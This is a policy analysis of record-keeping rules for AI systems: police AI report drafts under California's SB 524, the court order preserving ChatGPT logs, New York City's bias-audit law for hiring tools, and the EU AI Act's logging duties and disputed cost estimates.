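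EFF found the reason in a recorded discussion of the product. Axon's senior product manager for generative AI said the company did not store the draft "by design" because it did not want to "create more disclosure headaches" for its customers and for prosecutors. He may have meant the work of handing over more documents or the damage a draft could do to a case. Either way, few firms say so openly that they avoided keeping a record because someone might ask for it.

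Axon has also given a more ordinary reason in its guide, which says that drafts stay in the browser so that no reports end up outside the department's own records system. That is a sensible precaution with sensitive documents, but it doesn't explain why the department couldn't keep a copy. Another Axon director compared Draft One to a word processor, pointing out that nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report she types. EFF replied that a typed report has one author, whereas a Draft One report combines the work of a company's software and an officer. EFF has the better argument, because every version of a typed report is at least in the officer's own words.

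Some departments could not tell which reports had involved AI. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, one of the customers that Axon promoted most, told EFF that they could not list their Draft One reports because the reports were "not searchable". The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida found more than 3,000 Draft One reports from December 2024 to March 2025. It could do this because it required a line at the bottom of each report disclosing the use of AI, which cost almost nothing and let an employee find the reports by searching for "draft one".

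Axon could identify Draft One reports more easily than some of its customers could. In August 2024 a journalist asked the police in Frederick, Colorado, for their Draft One reports. An Axon representative first told the department that there was no filter for such reports and that Axon had not expected anyone to need one. The representative then wrote that Axon tracked these reports internally, and the representative exported the data.

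EFF also concluded, too strongly, that departments had no way to export a list of every officer who used Draft One. Axon's guide of 14 May 2025, two months before the investigation appeared, describes how to export the activity of all users and filter it for Draft One requests. But the export covered only Axon Evidence, the company's system for storing recordings. Departments that wrote their reports in Axon Records had to consult a separate log, and neither the export nor the log showed who had written which parts of a report.

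### What California now requires

California's SB 524, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires every police agency to have a policy on AI-written reports (statute reproduced in FindLaw, 2026). The San Diego Police Department (2025) noted in its order that this applies even to agencies that don't use AI. A report written partly or fully with AI must disclose this and name the program, and the officer must sign to confirm that the facts are correct. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with an audit trail that identifies the officer and any recordings used.

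| Record | Draft One, May 2025 | Draft One since December 2025, with retention on | Required by SB 524 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer who used the tool | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recordings used | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Original AI draft | No | Yes | Yes |
| What the officer dictated or typed for the AI | Only whether she did so | Only whether she did so | No |
| Versions between draft and report | No | No | No |

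An auditor can now compare the AI draft with the signed report and see what the officer changed, but she still can't always tell where the draft's facts came from. If the officer typed "he raised his fist" before generating the draft, the sentence may appear in the AI's text even though the officer supplied it. The law also requires the name of the program but not the model version.

The California Police Chiefs Association and PORAC, a police officers' lobbying group, opposed the bill. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025), PORAC objected to the costs of labour, training and storage. It also warned that defence lawyers could use the disclosure to cast doubt on a report, and that people might mistake errors in keeping drafts for deliberate violations. In the California Legislature's *SB 524* (2025), an analysis of the bill for the Assembly's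 vote, PORAC called these risks "unnecessary legal vulnerabilities".

Legislators dropped a requirement, found in an earlier version of the bill, that the audit trail name anyone who changed a report. They also added a rule that an AI draft is not the officer's statement, which makes it harder to present the draft in court as something the officer once claimed. These concessions reduce the legal risk of keeping the record without eliminating the record itself. By 8 September, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 524* (2025) listed only the Riverside and San Bernardino sheriffs as opponents.

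The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 524* (2025) estimates minor costs for each of about 600 agencies, but possibly more than $150,000 statewide. A total of $150,000 would average about $250 per agency, though the committee gave no upper limit and did not separate storage from other costs.

Storage is too cheap to be the main problem. An 800-word draft takes about five kilobytes, so 3,000 of them would need 15 megabytes, far less than the video that police already store. Handling requests for drafts costs more. If lawyers asked for one draft in twenty and each request took a clerk 15 minutes at $40 an hour, handling the requests would cost $1,500. These figures are invented, and they leave out the cost of losing a case because of what a draft revealed.

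### Did the law change the product?

Axon's May 2025 guide lists no setting in Draft One for keeping drafts, the most important record the law requires. The bill's sponsor, the California Public Defenders Association, was wrong to tell legislators that the product already had everything needed to comply and that police would only need to adjust its settings. When the governor signed the bill on 10 October, EFF warned that either Axon would have to change the product or officers would have to save drafts themselves.

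In KVPR's *New state law requires additional safeguards when police use generative AI* (2025), a Fresno police spokesman said that he did not expect the rules to be especially burdensome and that the department was working with its vendor on how to store the first draft.

Axon released the feature on 11 December 2025, 62 days after the governor signed the bill and three weeks before the law took effect. Axon (2025) wrote in its release notes that the feature "supports new legislation" and limited it to state and local police in the United States. The law almost certainly prompted the change. Engineering cost is a poor explanation for the feature's earlier absence, since Axon added it so quickly once customers needed the record to comply with the law.

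Draft retention is off by default. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) explains that this avoids storing drafts before a department has updated its policies. The reason is fair, but a Californian department that never changes the setting will violate SB 524 unless it saves its drafts another way. Another optional setting deletes each draft along with the recordings it was generated from. Axon advises departments that keep reports longer than recordings not to use this setting, because it would delete their drafts too early. SB 524 sets no penalty, and no published count shows how many departments have turned retention on.

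### The order to keep ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI faced the opposite demand in 2025, when a court made it keep records it had promised to delete. The New York Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for copyright infringement, alleging among other things that ChatGPT could reproduce its articles. Chat logs might show how often ChatGPT did so. OpenAI normally erased a conversation within 30 days of a user deleting it, and the newspaper and other publishers feared that evidence was disappearing. They suspected that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall were especially likely to delete the conversation.

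On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve the output logs it would otherwise delete and to store them separately. The order applied even if a user had requested deletion or a privacy law might require it.

OpenAI objected that the order imposed a heavy technical burden and that the publishers were only speculating about what the deleted conversations contained. Its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, wrote publicly that the demand "fundamentally conflicts with the privacy commitments we have made to our users". The order mostly affected ordinary users, because it did not apply to ChatGPT Enterprise or to business customers whose agreements said OpenAI would store none of their data.

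Wang refused to withdraw the order, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June 2025, pointing out that OpenAI's terms already allowed it to keep data for legal reasons. On 9 October, Wang signed an order that ended the general duty to preserve chat logs as of 26 September, about four and a half months after it began. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved and continue saving those from accounts the publishers had identified.

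The dispute then moved from keeping logs to handing them over. In November Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The sample came from December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order, so the records OpenAI ordinarily kept were enough to expose it to discovery.

### Whom does deletion protect?

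Deleting a ChatGPT conversation can protect the person who wrote it. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and marriages, and the log may be the only copy. If OpenAI keeps a log that a user chose to delete, and it is then stolen or leaked, it could hurt her badly. Deletion can also help OpenAI by removing evidence of copied articles, but that doesn't make the company's privacy argument any less true.

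Privacy is a much weaker defence of Axon's design. The police keep the recording and the final report, so deleting the draft hides very little about the people in it. The person under arrest did not ask for the deletion, and she may need the draft most if the software wrongly recorded her "yeah" as a confession. Deletion protects the officer, who avoids questions about her editing, and the prosecutor, who has one fewer document to disclose.

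Courts and legislators can protect people without losing the evidence. Wang required OpenAI to store the logs separately, and later had it remove identifying details from the sample. SB 524 bars vendors from selling or sharing police data for other purposes. Firms can also restrict who reads a record, as Anthropic does with its engineers, and still keep it for a court. Retained logs can still leak despite these protections, so a short retention period may be better for millions of private conversations. But when a five-kilobyte draft is of a document that could send someone to prison, it is hard to see a reason to delete it other than to avoid the trouble of disclosing it.

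## New York City's hiring law: the price of complying and of ignoring it

Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer that uses software to screen job applicants must hire an independent auditor every year to test whether the software favours some groups, and must publish the results. Employers therefore have to pay for a new record, whereas California's police must keep a draft that their software already produces. New York began enforcing its law on 5 July 2023. Because the fines run by the day, it is fairly easy to calculate when ignoring the law would save an employer money.

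### What employers must do

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for a job or promotion in the city unless the tool has a yearly bias audit. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice before using the tool on them. The auditor must not have helped build or use the tool, and must not work for, or have a financial interest in, the employer or the tool's vendor.

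Local Law 144 does not require an employer to act on the results of a bias audit. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, confirms this in its guidance *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) but warns that other laws still prohibit discrimination. Local Law 144 also does not require an employer to keep any candidate's score. A candidate can ask what data the tool uses and how long the employer keeps it, but the law sets no retention period. A bias audit provides evidence only about groups, and a rejected candidate who disputes her score may find that nobody kept it.

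### How to compute an impact ratio

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who move forward. The auditor divides this by the highest rate of any group to get the impact ratio. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool selects 50 men and 45 women. The selection rates are 50 and 45 per cent, so the women's impact ratio is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Black women.

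Under a federal rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a hiring procedure disadvantages a group. The tool in the example would fall below 0.8 if it selected fewer than 40 women. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied.

Ratios for small groups are unreliable. In a worked example in the city's rules, with 2,571 applicants, the only ratio below 0.8 is for Native American women. The tool selected seven of the 17, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 0.90. The rules also let auditors leave out any category with less than 2 per cent of the data, including this one. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, whose company Eticas sells bias audits, object in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) that this excludes some of the people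 most at risk.

If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. This can hide a large difference in who gets selected. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, which gives a ratio of 1. If the employer then interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 15 of them are men, the selection rates are 15 and 5 per cent and the ratio is 0.33. The auditor only has to report the first ratio. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) criticises the use of the median because employers set their own cutoffs.

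### Who decides whether the law applies?

The law covers a tool only if it replaces or "substantially assists" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

Two employers could buy the same program for scoring applicants but have different duties. An employer that weights the score at 40 per cent, and experience and references at 30 per cent each, needs an audit, while one that weights the score at 30 per cent and experience at 40 per cent doesn't, even though the score may still decide many close cases.

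Each employer makes this judgement itself and does not have to report or explain it to the city. To prove an employer wrong, the city would need evidence of how recruiters used the scores, like the record of human edits in the loan case. If the employer never kept such a record, the city will find it hard to contradict the employer's account.

In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) reviewed the public comments on the city's draft rules and found that vendors wanted narrower definitions. Civil society groups often asked the city to delete the "substantially assist" test, warning that employers would use it to exempt themselves, but the city kept it.

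### Few employers posted an audit

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for audits as a job seeker might, in October and November 2023. Each student was assigned a few employers and had up to 30 minutes to research each one. Among 391 employers, they found 18 with audit reports and 13 with notices to candidates. Among the 267 advertising jobs in New York City at the time, they found 14 with audit reports and 12 with notices.

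The 95 per cent of employers without a posted audit did not necessarily break the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might consider itself exempt or might be hiding a bad result, and an outsider cannot tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They also emailed the employers and received 26 replies, 23 of which said that the law did not apply. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in the city. Most firms in the sample recruit Cornell graduates. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent to applicants.

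Gerchick and colleagues searched for much longer, spending hundreds of hours over more than a year. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports covering 116 audits, and about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies had a report. They found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although an employer that keeps using a tool needs a new audit every year. Some employers and auditors had overwritten the old report by posting the new one at the same web address. Reports often lacked a version number for the tool, so a reader could not tell whether a change in the ratios reflected a change in the software.

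### What the audits leave out

The calculations in a bias audit are easy, but the auditor first has to get the data. Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. Several said that vendors withheld data as proprietary or sensitive, or that confidentiality agreements blocked access. The law puts no duty on vendors, so the employer and its auditor have to persuade them to share the data.

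Cen and Alur point out that the rules also largely let auditors decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that a dishonest auditor could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Gerchick and colleagues found that 75 per cent of reports used data on real applicants and 16 per cent used test data, while the source of the rest was unclear. In at least one case, the test data included scores from a random number generator, which don't measure how the tool treats people. An employer may also rely on an audit that pools data from several of the vendor's customers, even if little or none of the data comes from that employer.

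Missing information about applicants is a more common problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest. The auditor must state how many there are but leaves them out of the ratios.

Suppose the earlier example also included 25 applicants of unknown sex, all of whom were women. If the tool rejected them all, it selected 45 of 125 women, or 36 per cent, and the ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.72. If it selected them all, the women's rate is 56 per cent, higher than the men's. The published ratio of 0.9 therefore does not establish that the tool meets the four-fifths rule.

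Gerchick and colleagues did the same calculation for the audits that reported the number of unknown applicants and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8. This is an extreme case because it puts every unknown applicant in one group. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

Cost does not explain these gaps well, since adding an optional question to an application form costs little. Some applicants prefer not to answer, and some employers do not ask because they consider the information sensitive. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that some clients wrongly believed they could not be biased if they had no demographic data. The city forbids auditors to guess race or sex, for example from names, but Groves and colleagues heard that some still did. One client had assumed that half its applicants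 were men and half were women.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors also publish the selection rate for applicants of unknown race or sex. Employers already have this figure, and it would at least show whether a tool rejected these applicants unusually often.

### One violation or seventeen

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP had checked the audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt report that these concerned the quality of the audits,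 the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells bias audits, so it gains if employers expect stricter enforcement.

The 17 potential violations don't show how many employers ignore the law, because all 32 companies checked had already published an audit. Their names came from lists by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, which did not include companies that had published nothing.

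Otherwise DCWP mostly waited for complaints. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Real complaints were rare, which is unsurprising because a candidate who receives no notice is unlikely to know that a tool has screened her.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The regulator was therefore under cost pressure too. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to handle complaints better and review audits more closely. It declined to search for violators beyond the complaints it received or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

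The department has since gained a larger budget, more staff, a data analysis division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm's November warning to clients. The warning advises employers to list their automated hiring tools. Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division* reports that the new division helped recover $131.5 million for food delivery workers. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes a judgment with more than $2.2 million in penalties against an employment agency that had charged job seekers illegal fees. Neither case involved Local Law 144, and no fine under that law seems to have become public.

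### The break-even chance of a fine

Let *C* be the cost of an audit, *F* the fine for not having one and *p* the chance of having to pay it. An employer that considers only money complies if *C* is less than *pF*, so the break-even chance is *C* / *F*.

The law sets a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Every day of use without a valid audit is a separate violation. A full year of use without one therefore costs $546,500 at the highest rates ($500 + 364 × $1,500).

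The three audit fees in the table are assumptions, because none of the three compliance studies reports a typical fee. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino say only that their software costs "a fraction" of a manual audit. The table also assumes that the law clearly covers the tool and that a fine is the only consequence of not complying.

| Fine | $5,000 audit | $20,000 audit | $50,000 audit |
|---|---|---|---|
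| One year at the highest rates: $546,500 | 0.9% | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| One year at $500 a day: $182,500 | 2.7% | 11.0% | 27.4% |
| 30 days at the highest rates: $44,000 | 11.4% | 45.5% | Never worth it |
| A single first violation: $500 | Never worth it | Never worth it | Never worth it |

If the city fined an employer at the highest rates for every day of a year, a $20,000 audit would be worth buying once the chance of a fine exceeded about one in 27. If the city instead fined employers $500 and then let them correct the problem, none of these audits would be worth buying, however often it inspected. An employer that uses a tool one month a year has much less reason to comply than one that uses it every day.

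Employers have even less financial reason to audit a tool when it is unclear whether the law covers it. If the city could prove its case against only half the employers it investigated, it would have to investigate 7.3 per cent of employers a year, instead of 3.7 per cent, for the $20,000 audit to pay for itself.

Suppose 1,000 employers needed an audit and had none. For the expected fine to match the price of an audit, the city would have to fine about 37 of them every year, each for a full year of unaudited use. If it fined only one, each employer's expected fine would be about $547, and only an audit cheaper than that would save money. Until mid-2025, the actual chance of a fine was probably lower than one in 1,000. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action, and according to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller found that such actions were rare.

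Fines for failing to notify candidates could change this calculation. The law treats failure to give a candidate notice as a separate violation, and one auditor told Groves and colleagues that it was unclear whether fines applied per candidate. If they do, an employer that screened 10,000 people without notice could owe around $5 million, and the break-even chance for a $20,000 audit would fall to 0.4 per cent. The city could therefore make the law a much stronger deterrent without changing it, but it would have to bring a case first.

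### Fee, publicity or evidence?

Some employers objected to the expense. An auditor told Groves and colleagues that the "first hurdle" was clients who asked whether an audit was a good use of resources. But employers that use the same tool can share an audit if each contributes its data. If 40 employers split a $20,000 audit evenly, each pays $500, which is also the city's maximum fine for a first violation on a single day.

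According to Wright and colleagues, several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a tool the law covered but declined to post the results. The fee can't explain this either, because the clients had already paid it and uploading a document costs almost nothing. They must have been worried about what readers would do with the results.

Wright and colleagues suspect that employers were worried about lawsuits. If an employer publishes a ratio below 0.8, an applicant's lawyer can use it without having to obtain the data and calculate it herself. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two categories, and did not reply when the researchers contacted it.

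Even a modest legal risk from an audit could cost an employer more than the auditor's fee. Wright and colleagues mention iTutorGroup, which agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 to settle a federal case over software that rejected older applicants. Suppose an unfavourable audit made a settlement of that size ten percentage points more likely. The expected cost would be $36,500, and adding it to a $20,000 fee would raise the break-even chance of a full year's fine from 3.7 to 10.3 per cent. The ten-point increase is invented, and Local Law 144 does not require audits to test for age bias.

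Fear of lawsuits is hard to separate from fear of bad publicity, because both give an employer a reason to hide a poor result. But an employer that feared lawsuits would be safer without an audit, because the other side may obtain even an unpublished one through discovery. An employer worried only about its reputation could commission an audit and keep it private. DLA Piper advises employers to consider having outside lawyers conduct a "privileged" review of their existing audits, which employers could normally withhold from an opponent in court. That advice suggests that lawyers take the risk of a lawsuit seriously.

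But many employers published unfavourable results. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 per cent of audits. Wright and colleagues had earlier found only nine of 386 ratios below 0.8, and suspected that employers were publishing mainly good results. The two findings are compatible, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios and Gerchick and colleagues had a larger and later collection. Still, the later figure makes it less likely that employers systematically hid bad audits. The best remaining evidence that some did comes from interviews with auditors.

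An employer that decides the law does not apply to it avoids paying for an audit, publishing the results and creating evidence that could be used against it. Many of the 23 employers that told Wright and colleagues the law did not apply to them may have been right, but hardly anyone was checking. Weak enforcement therefore explains the shortage of audits better than their price does. Legal risk probably explains why some employers withheld audits they had already bought.

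Events in 2026 could help test this. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* that a federal memo in June argued against enforcing disparate-impact rules, although private lawsuits against the hiring software vendors Workday and Eightfold continue. If employers were mainly afraid of federal regulators, they should have posted more audits after the memo. If they were ignoring the law because nobody enforced it, the number should rise once DCWP starts issuing fines. Nobody seems to have published a count of the audits since November 2024.

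## The EU AI Act's record-keeping rules

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, will require firms to document a system and log what it does, whereas a New York employer can obey Local Law 144 without keeping any candidate's score. In July 2026, days before most of the EU duties were due to take effect, the EU postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

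The duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some are used to judge people in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Others are safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices. Under the Act, a firm that sells CV-ranking software is a provider, and an employer that uses it is a deployer.

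### What each article requires

| Article | Who must comply | Record | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and Annex IV | Provider | Technical documentation of the system's design, data and tests | Ten years, under Article 18 |
| 12 | Provider | A system that can log events automatically | The system's lifetime |
| 18 | Provider | Technical documentation, quality management documents, certifiers' decisions and the declaration that the system complies | Ten years after the system goes on the market |
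| 19 | Provider | Logs under its control | At least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Logs under its control | At least six months |

The provider must write the technical documentation before the system goes on the market (European Commission, *Article 11*). This documentation must include the test data, the measures of accuracy and of possible discrimination, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed (European Commission, Annex IV). A signed report is better evidence than the documents that Raji and colleagues' auditors had to ask teams to write after the fact. A lender would also find it hard to produce such a report if it had never tested its models for disparate impact, as Massachusetts alleged of Earnest.

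The ten years run from the system's release, not from each decision. If a provider starts selling a credit model in January 2028, it can discard the documents in January 2038, even if a customer used the model to refuse someone credit a month earlier. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, also shows that each member state must decide how its authorities can still get the documents if a provider goes bankrupt. This is useful because many AI firms are young.

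The provider usually holds the logs if the software runs on its servers, and the employer, as deployer, usually holds them if it installs the software on its own machines. Authorities can demand a provider's logs if they give reasons. A rejected applicant is told that a high-risk system was involved and can ask the deployer for an explanation, but these rules don't entitle her to the log.

Banks and other financial institutions must keep the logs with the documents that EU financial services law already requires, so the retention period may differ. In a European version of the loan case, the applicant's chances in November would depend partly on which law covered her lender.

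### Which events belong in the log?

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires the log to record events that help people spot risks or substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release, and supervise its operation. The article lists specific events only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. The list does not include inputs that produced no match.

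For every other system, the provider has to work out which events are relevant. Suppose one provider of CV-ranking software logs crashes and each month's average score. Another logs every application, the model version, the score and any change by a recruiter. Both could argue that their logs help an employer monitor the software, but an auditor could reconstruct one applicant's rejection only from the second log. A provider short of money has a reason to keep the first kind of log and make that argument, though it would probably lose because Article 12 requires traceability suited to the system's purpose.

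Engineers and researchers have proposed fuller readings of Article 12. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, recommends logging each use of the model and tracking the experiments and datasets behind it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even a log of inputs, outputs and model versions is not enough when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confusion about who was supposed to check what. The Commission has to publish guidelines on Article 12, which could settle how much of this a provider must log.

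Article 12 also does not require logs to be tamper-evident. Article 15 requires a system to resist outsiders' attempts to change its outputs or performance, but this does not cover a provider's own employees. A firm could therefore keep its logs for six months, as Article 19 requires, in a form that its staff could alter without detection.

A provider may also lack the facts it has to document. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes work with developers and compliance staff at a bank on a hypothetical hiring system built on another company's language model. The firm that builds the hiring system is legally responsible for its compliance, but some of the technical information it needs belongs to the model's developer. Secrecy is the immediate obstacle, but commercial pressure contributes too. Punzi and colleagues point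 out that market and financial pressures push firms towards the newest models, and closed models have tended to outperform open ones.

### Where the 17 per cent came from

People who argue that the Act is too expensive often cite an overhead of 17 per cent. The figure comes from a study that the Brussels research institute CEPS and two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone, carried out for the Commission in late 2020. It applies to high-risk systems at firms that meet none of the requirements beforehand. Such a firm would pay another €34,000 to comply for a system that cost €200,000. A firm already doing half of the work, measured by cost, would pay €17,000.

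The figure became famous as a total of €31 billion, which Mueller announced in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* and newspapers repeated. The total came from a report by the Center for Data Innovation, a group that a later academic analysis called a "high-profile US lobbyist". CEPS objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the Center had apparently multiplied 17 per cent by all European spending on AI, although the study had assumed that only 10 per cent of systems would be high-risk and the Commission expected between 5 and 15 per cent.

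Applying the study's 10 per cent to the €31 billion gives about €3.1 billion over five years, and applying the Commission's range gives €1.6 billion to €4.7 billion. These totals are still too high, because many firms already test their systems for accuracy and would have done so without the Act. CEPS also criticised the Center for treating whole sectors as high-risk. In education, for example, the proposal covered only software that assesses students or decides who gets a place.

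CEPS was defending its own work, but its objection is correct, because a cost that applies to only one system in ten should not be counted for all ten. The 10 per cent figure is much less certain. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Mueller had already said, correctly, that the debate depended on how many systems would count as high-risk. *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, the academic analysis, criticised both the Commission's estimates and the Center's.

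A cost estimate given as a percentage also depends on what it is a percentage of. Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues (2022), in *The AI Act*, modelled a small firm's costs in four scenarios. One started from the market value of AI and another from spending on research and development. A firm that sells a cheap product after years of expensive research would get very different estimates from the two.

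The technology association DIGITALEUROPE has since put the cost of the Act at about €3.3 billion a year, according to Digital Watch's *DIGITALEUROPE urges changes to EU AI Act rules for industry*. That is roughly five times the corrected figure, which works out at about €0.6 billion a year. The two estimates may not cover the same costs, and no firm has yet had to comply with the high-risk rules, so nobody can check either against real accounts.

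### Does a small firm pay €400,000?

Mueller also warned that a typical small or mid-sized firm deploying a high-risk system would face costs of up to €400,000. CEPS traced this figure to two numbers in its own study. Setting up a quality management system, meaning a firm's written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products, would cost between €193,000 and €330,000, and maintaining it would cost another €71,400 a year. The Center probably added the highest setup cost to one year of maintenance, which makes €401,400.

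| Source | Firm | One-off cost | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEPS | Provider with no quality management system | €193,000–330,000 | €71,400 |
| Mueller | Small or mid-sized firm that deploys a high-risk system | Up to €400,000, set-up and upkeep combined | Not separated |
| *The Parliament Magazine* | Firm of 50 people that makes AI for industry | €320,000–600,000 | Up to €150,000 |
| *Making digital regulation work* | Small and mid-sized firms that apply the technical standards | Not given | From about €200,000 |

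The last two rows come from The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, which argues industry's case, and *Making digital regulation work*, an article on an OECD website that called for a delay.

Mueller's number is a reasonable upper estimate of the first-year cost for a provider that has no quality management system. It does not apply to deployers, such as an employer that buys CV-ranking software, because only providers need such a system. It also does not apply to a typical provider if Commission staff were right that most companies making AI systems already have one. According to ITIF, the staff gave this as their reason for leaving the expense out of the official assessment, and said that including it would be "misleading". Their assumption is fair for a maker of medical devices, but less so for a ten-person company that has just started selling hiring software.

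However, €400,000 would be too low an estimate for a provider that stays in business. At the top of CEPS's range, set-up and five years of maintenance would cost €687,000, although the firm can reuse the system for its next product.

Neither of the well-known cost figures separates out logging. The 17 per cent figure covers all the requirements together, from data quality to human oversight. The €400,000 figure is for quality management, which has thirteen components, including a strategy for regulatory compliance, plans for reporting serious incidents and a division of responsibilities among staff. Record-keeping is one of the thirteen, so most of the €400,000 is for other things.

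### What the EU changed in July 2026

The European Union's amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July. It delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, for systems used to evaluate people, such as hiring and credit software. For AI in regulated products, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

It also extended concessions for small and medium-sized firms to "small mid-caps". Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes these as larger firms with fewer than 750 employees and either up to €150 million in annual turnover or up to €129 million in assets.

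| Duty | Change for smaller firms |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Small and medium-sized firms and small mid-caps can use a simplified official form, which certifiers must accept |
| Quality management | All small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked companies can simplify some elements; previously only the very smallest could |
| Fines | For small mid-caps, most fines stop at a fixed sum or a percentage of turnover, whichever is lower |
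| Logging and six-month retention | None |
| Ten-year retention of documents | None |

A firm of ten people has to keep its logs for as long as a multinational does. Legislators simplified the paperwork for small firms but did not relax the logging requirements. They may have thought logging was cheap, but the regulation does not explain the choice.

Many existing systems will be exempt from these duties. If a provider puts a system on the market before the new date, the rules apply only after a significant change to its design. A firm that launches hiring software in November 2027 could still sell that design in 2030 without an Article 12 log, while a rival that launches a similar product a month later would need one from the start. Providers therefore have a reason to release early and then avoid redesigning. Firms that frequently update their models may soon lose the exemption, but it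 is unclear whether retraining a model on new data would count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

To check a claim that a design has not changed, an authority would need a version history going back to the launch, but the Act does not require firms claiming the exemption to keep one.

The amendment is stricter about suppliers. Some already had to share technical information with companies that built high-risk systems from their products, and authorities can now fine them for failing to do so. This might help the providers that Punzi and colleagues worried about. But a developer that clearly forbids customers to turn its AI system into a high-risk one does not have to hand over the documentation if a customer does so anyway.

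The EU also kept a safeguard that New York lacks. A provider may decide that its hiring or credit system is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk of harm, but it must then write down its reasons before release and register the system in a public database. The amendment shortened the registration form but kept both duties.

### Missing standards or high costs?

The official reason for the delay was that European standards bodies were late with technical standards and some countries had not set up the authorities that would enforce the Act. Technical standards turn a broad duty, such as Article 12's, into specifications that an engineer can follow. The European Union argued in the regulation that keeping the old date under these conditions would have risked a significant increase in costs.

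This explanation is credible. According to *Making digital regulation work*, most of the roughly 35 planned standards would not be ready until the end of 2025 or early 2026, and a firm could need six to 12 months to apply one. Firms would have had to start building logs for August 2026 before knowing what the standard required, and some would have had to build them twice. The article recommended a delay of at least 12 months, and providers of hiring and credit software got 16 months.

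Missing standards and high costs are therefore partly the same reason. Industry also wanted fewer duties, which late standards do not justify. In Orgalim's *AI Omnibus is a missed opportunity for administrative clean up* (2026), a statement from March, European technology trade bodies complained that the AI Act overlapped with other rules and that companies faced double or triple regulation. Legislators partly agreed. They moved machinery to a separate regime and allowed the Commission to limit duties that other product laws already cover. They did not cut the logging rules for everyone, as they could have done if cost had been their main concern.

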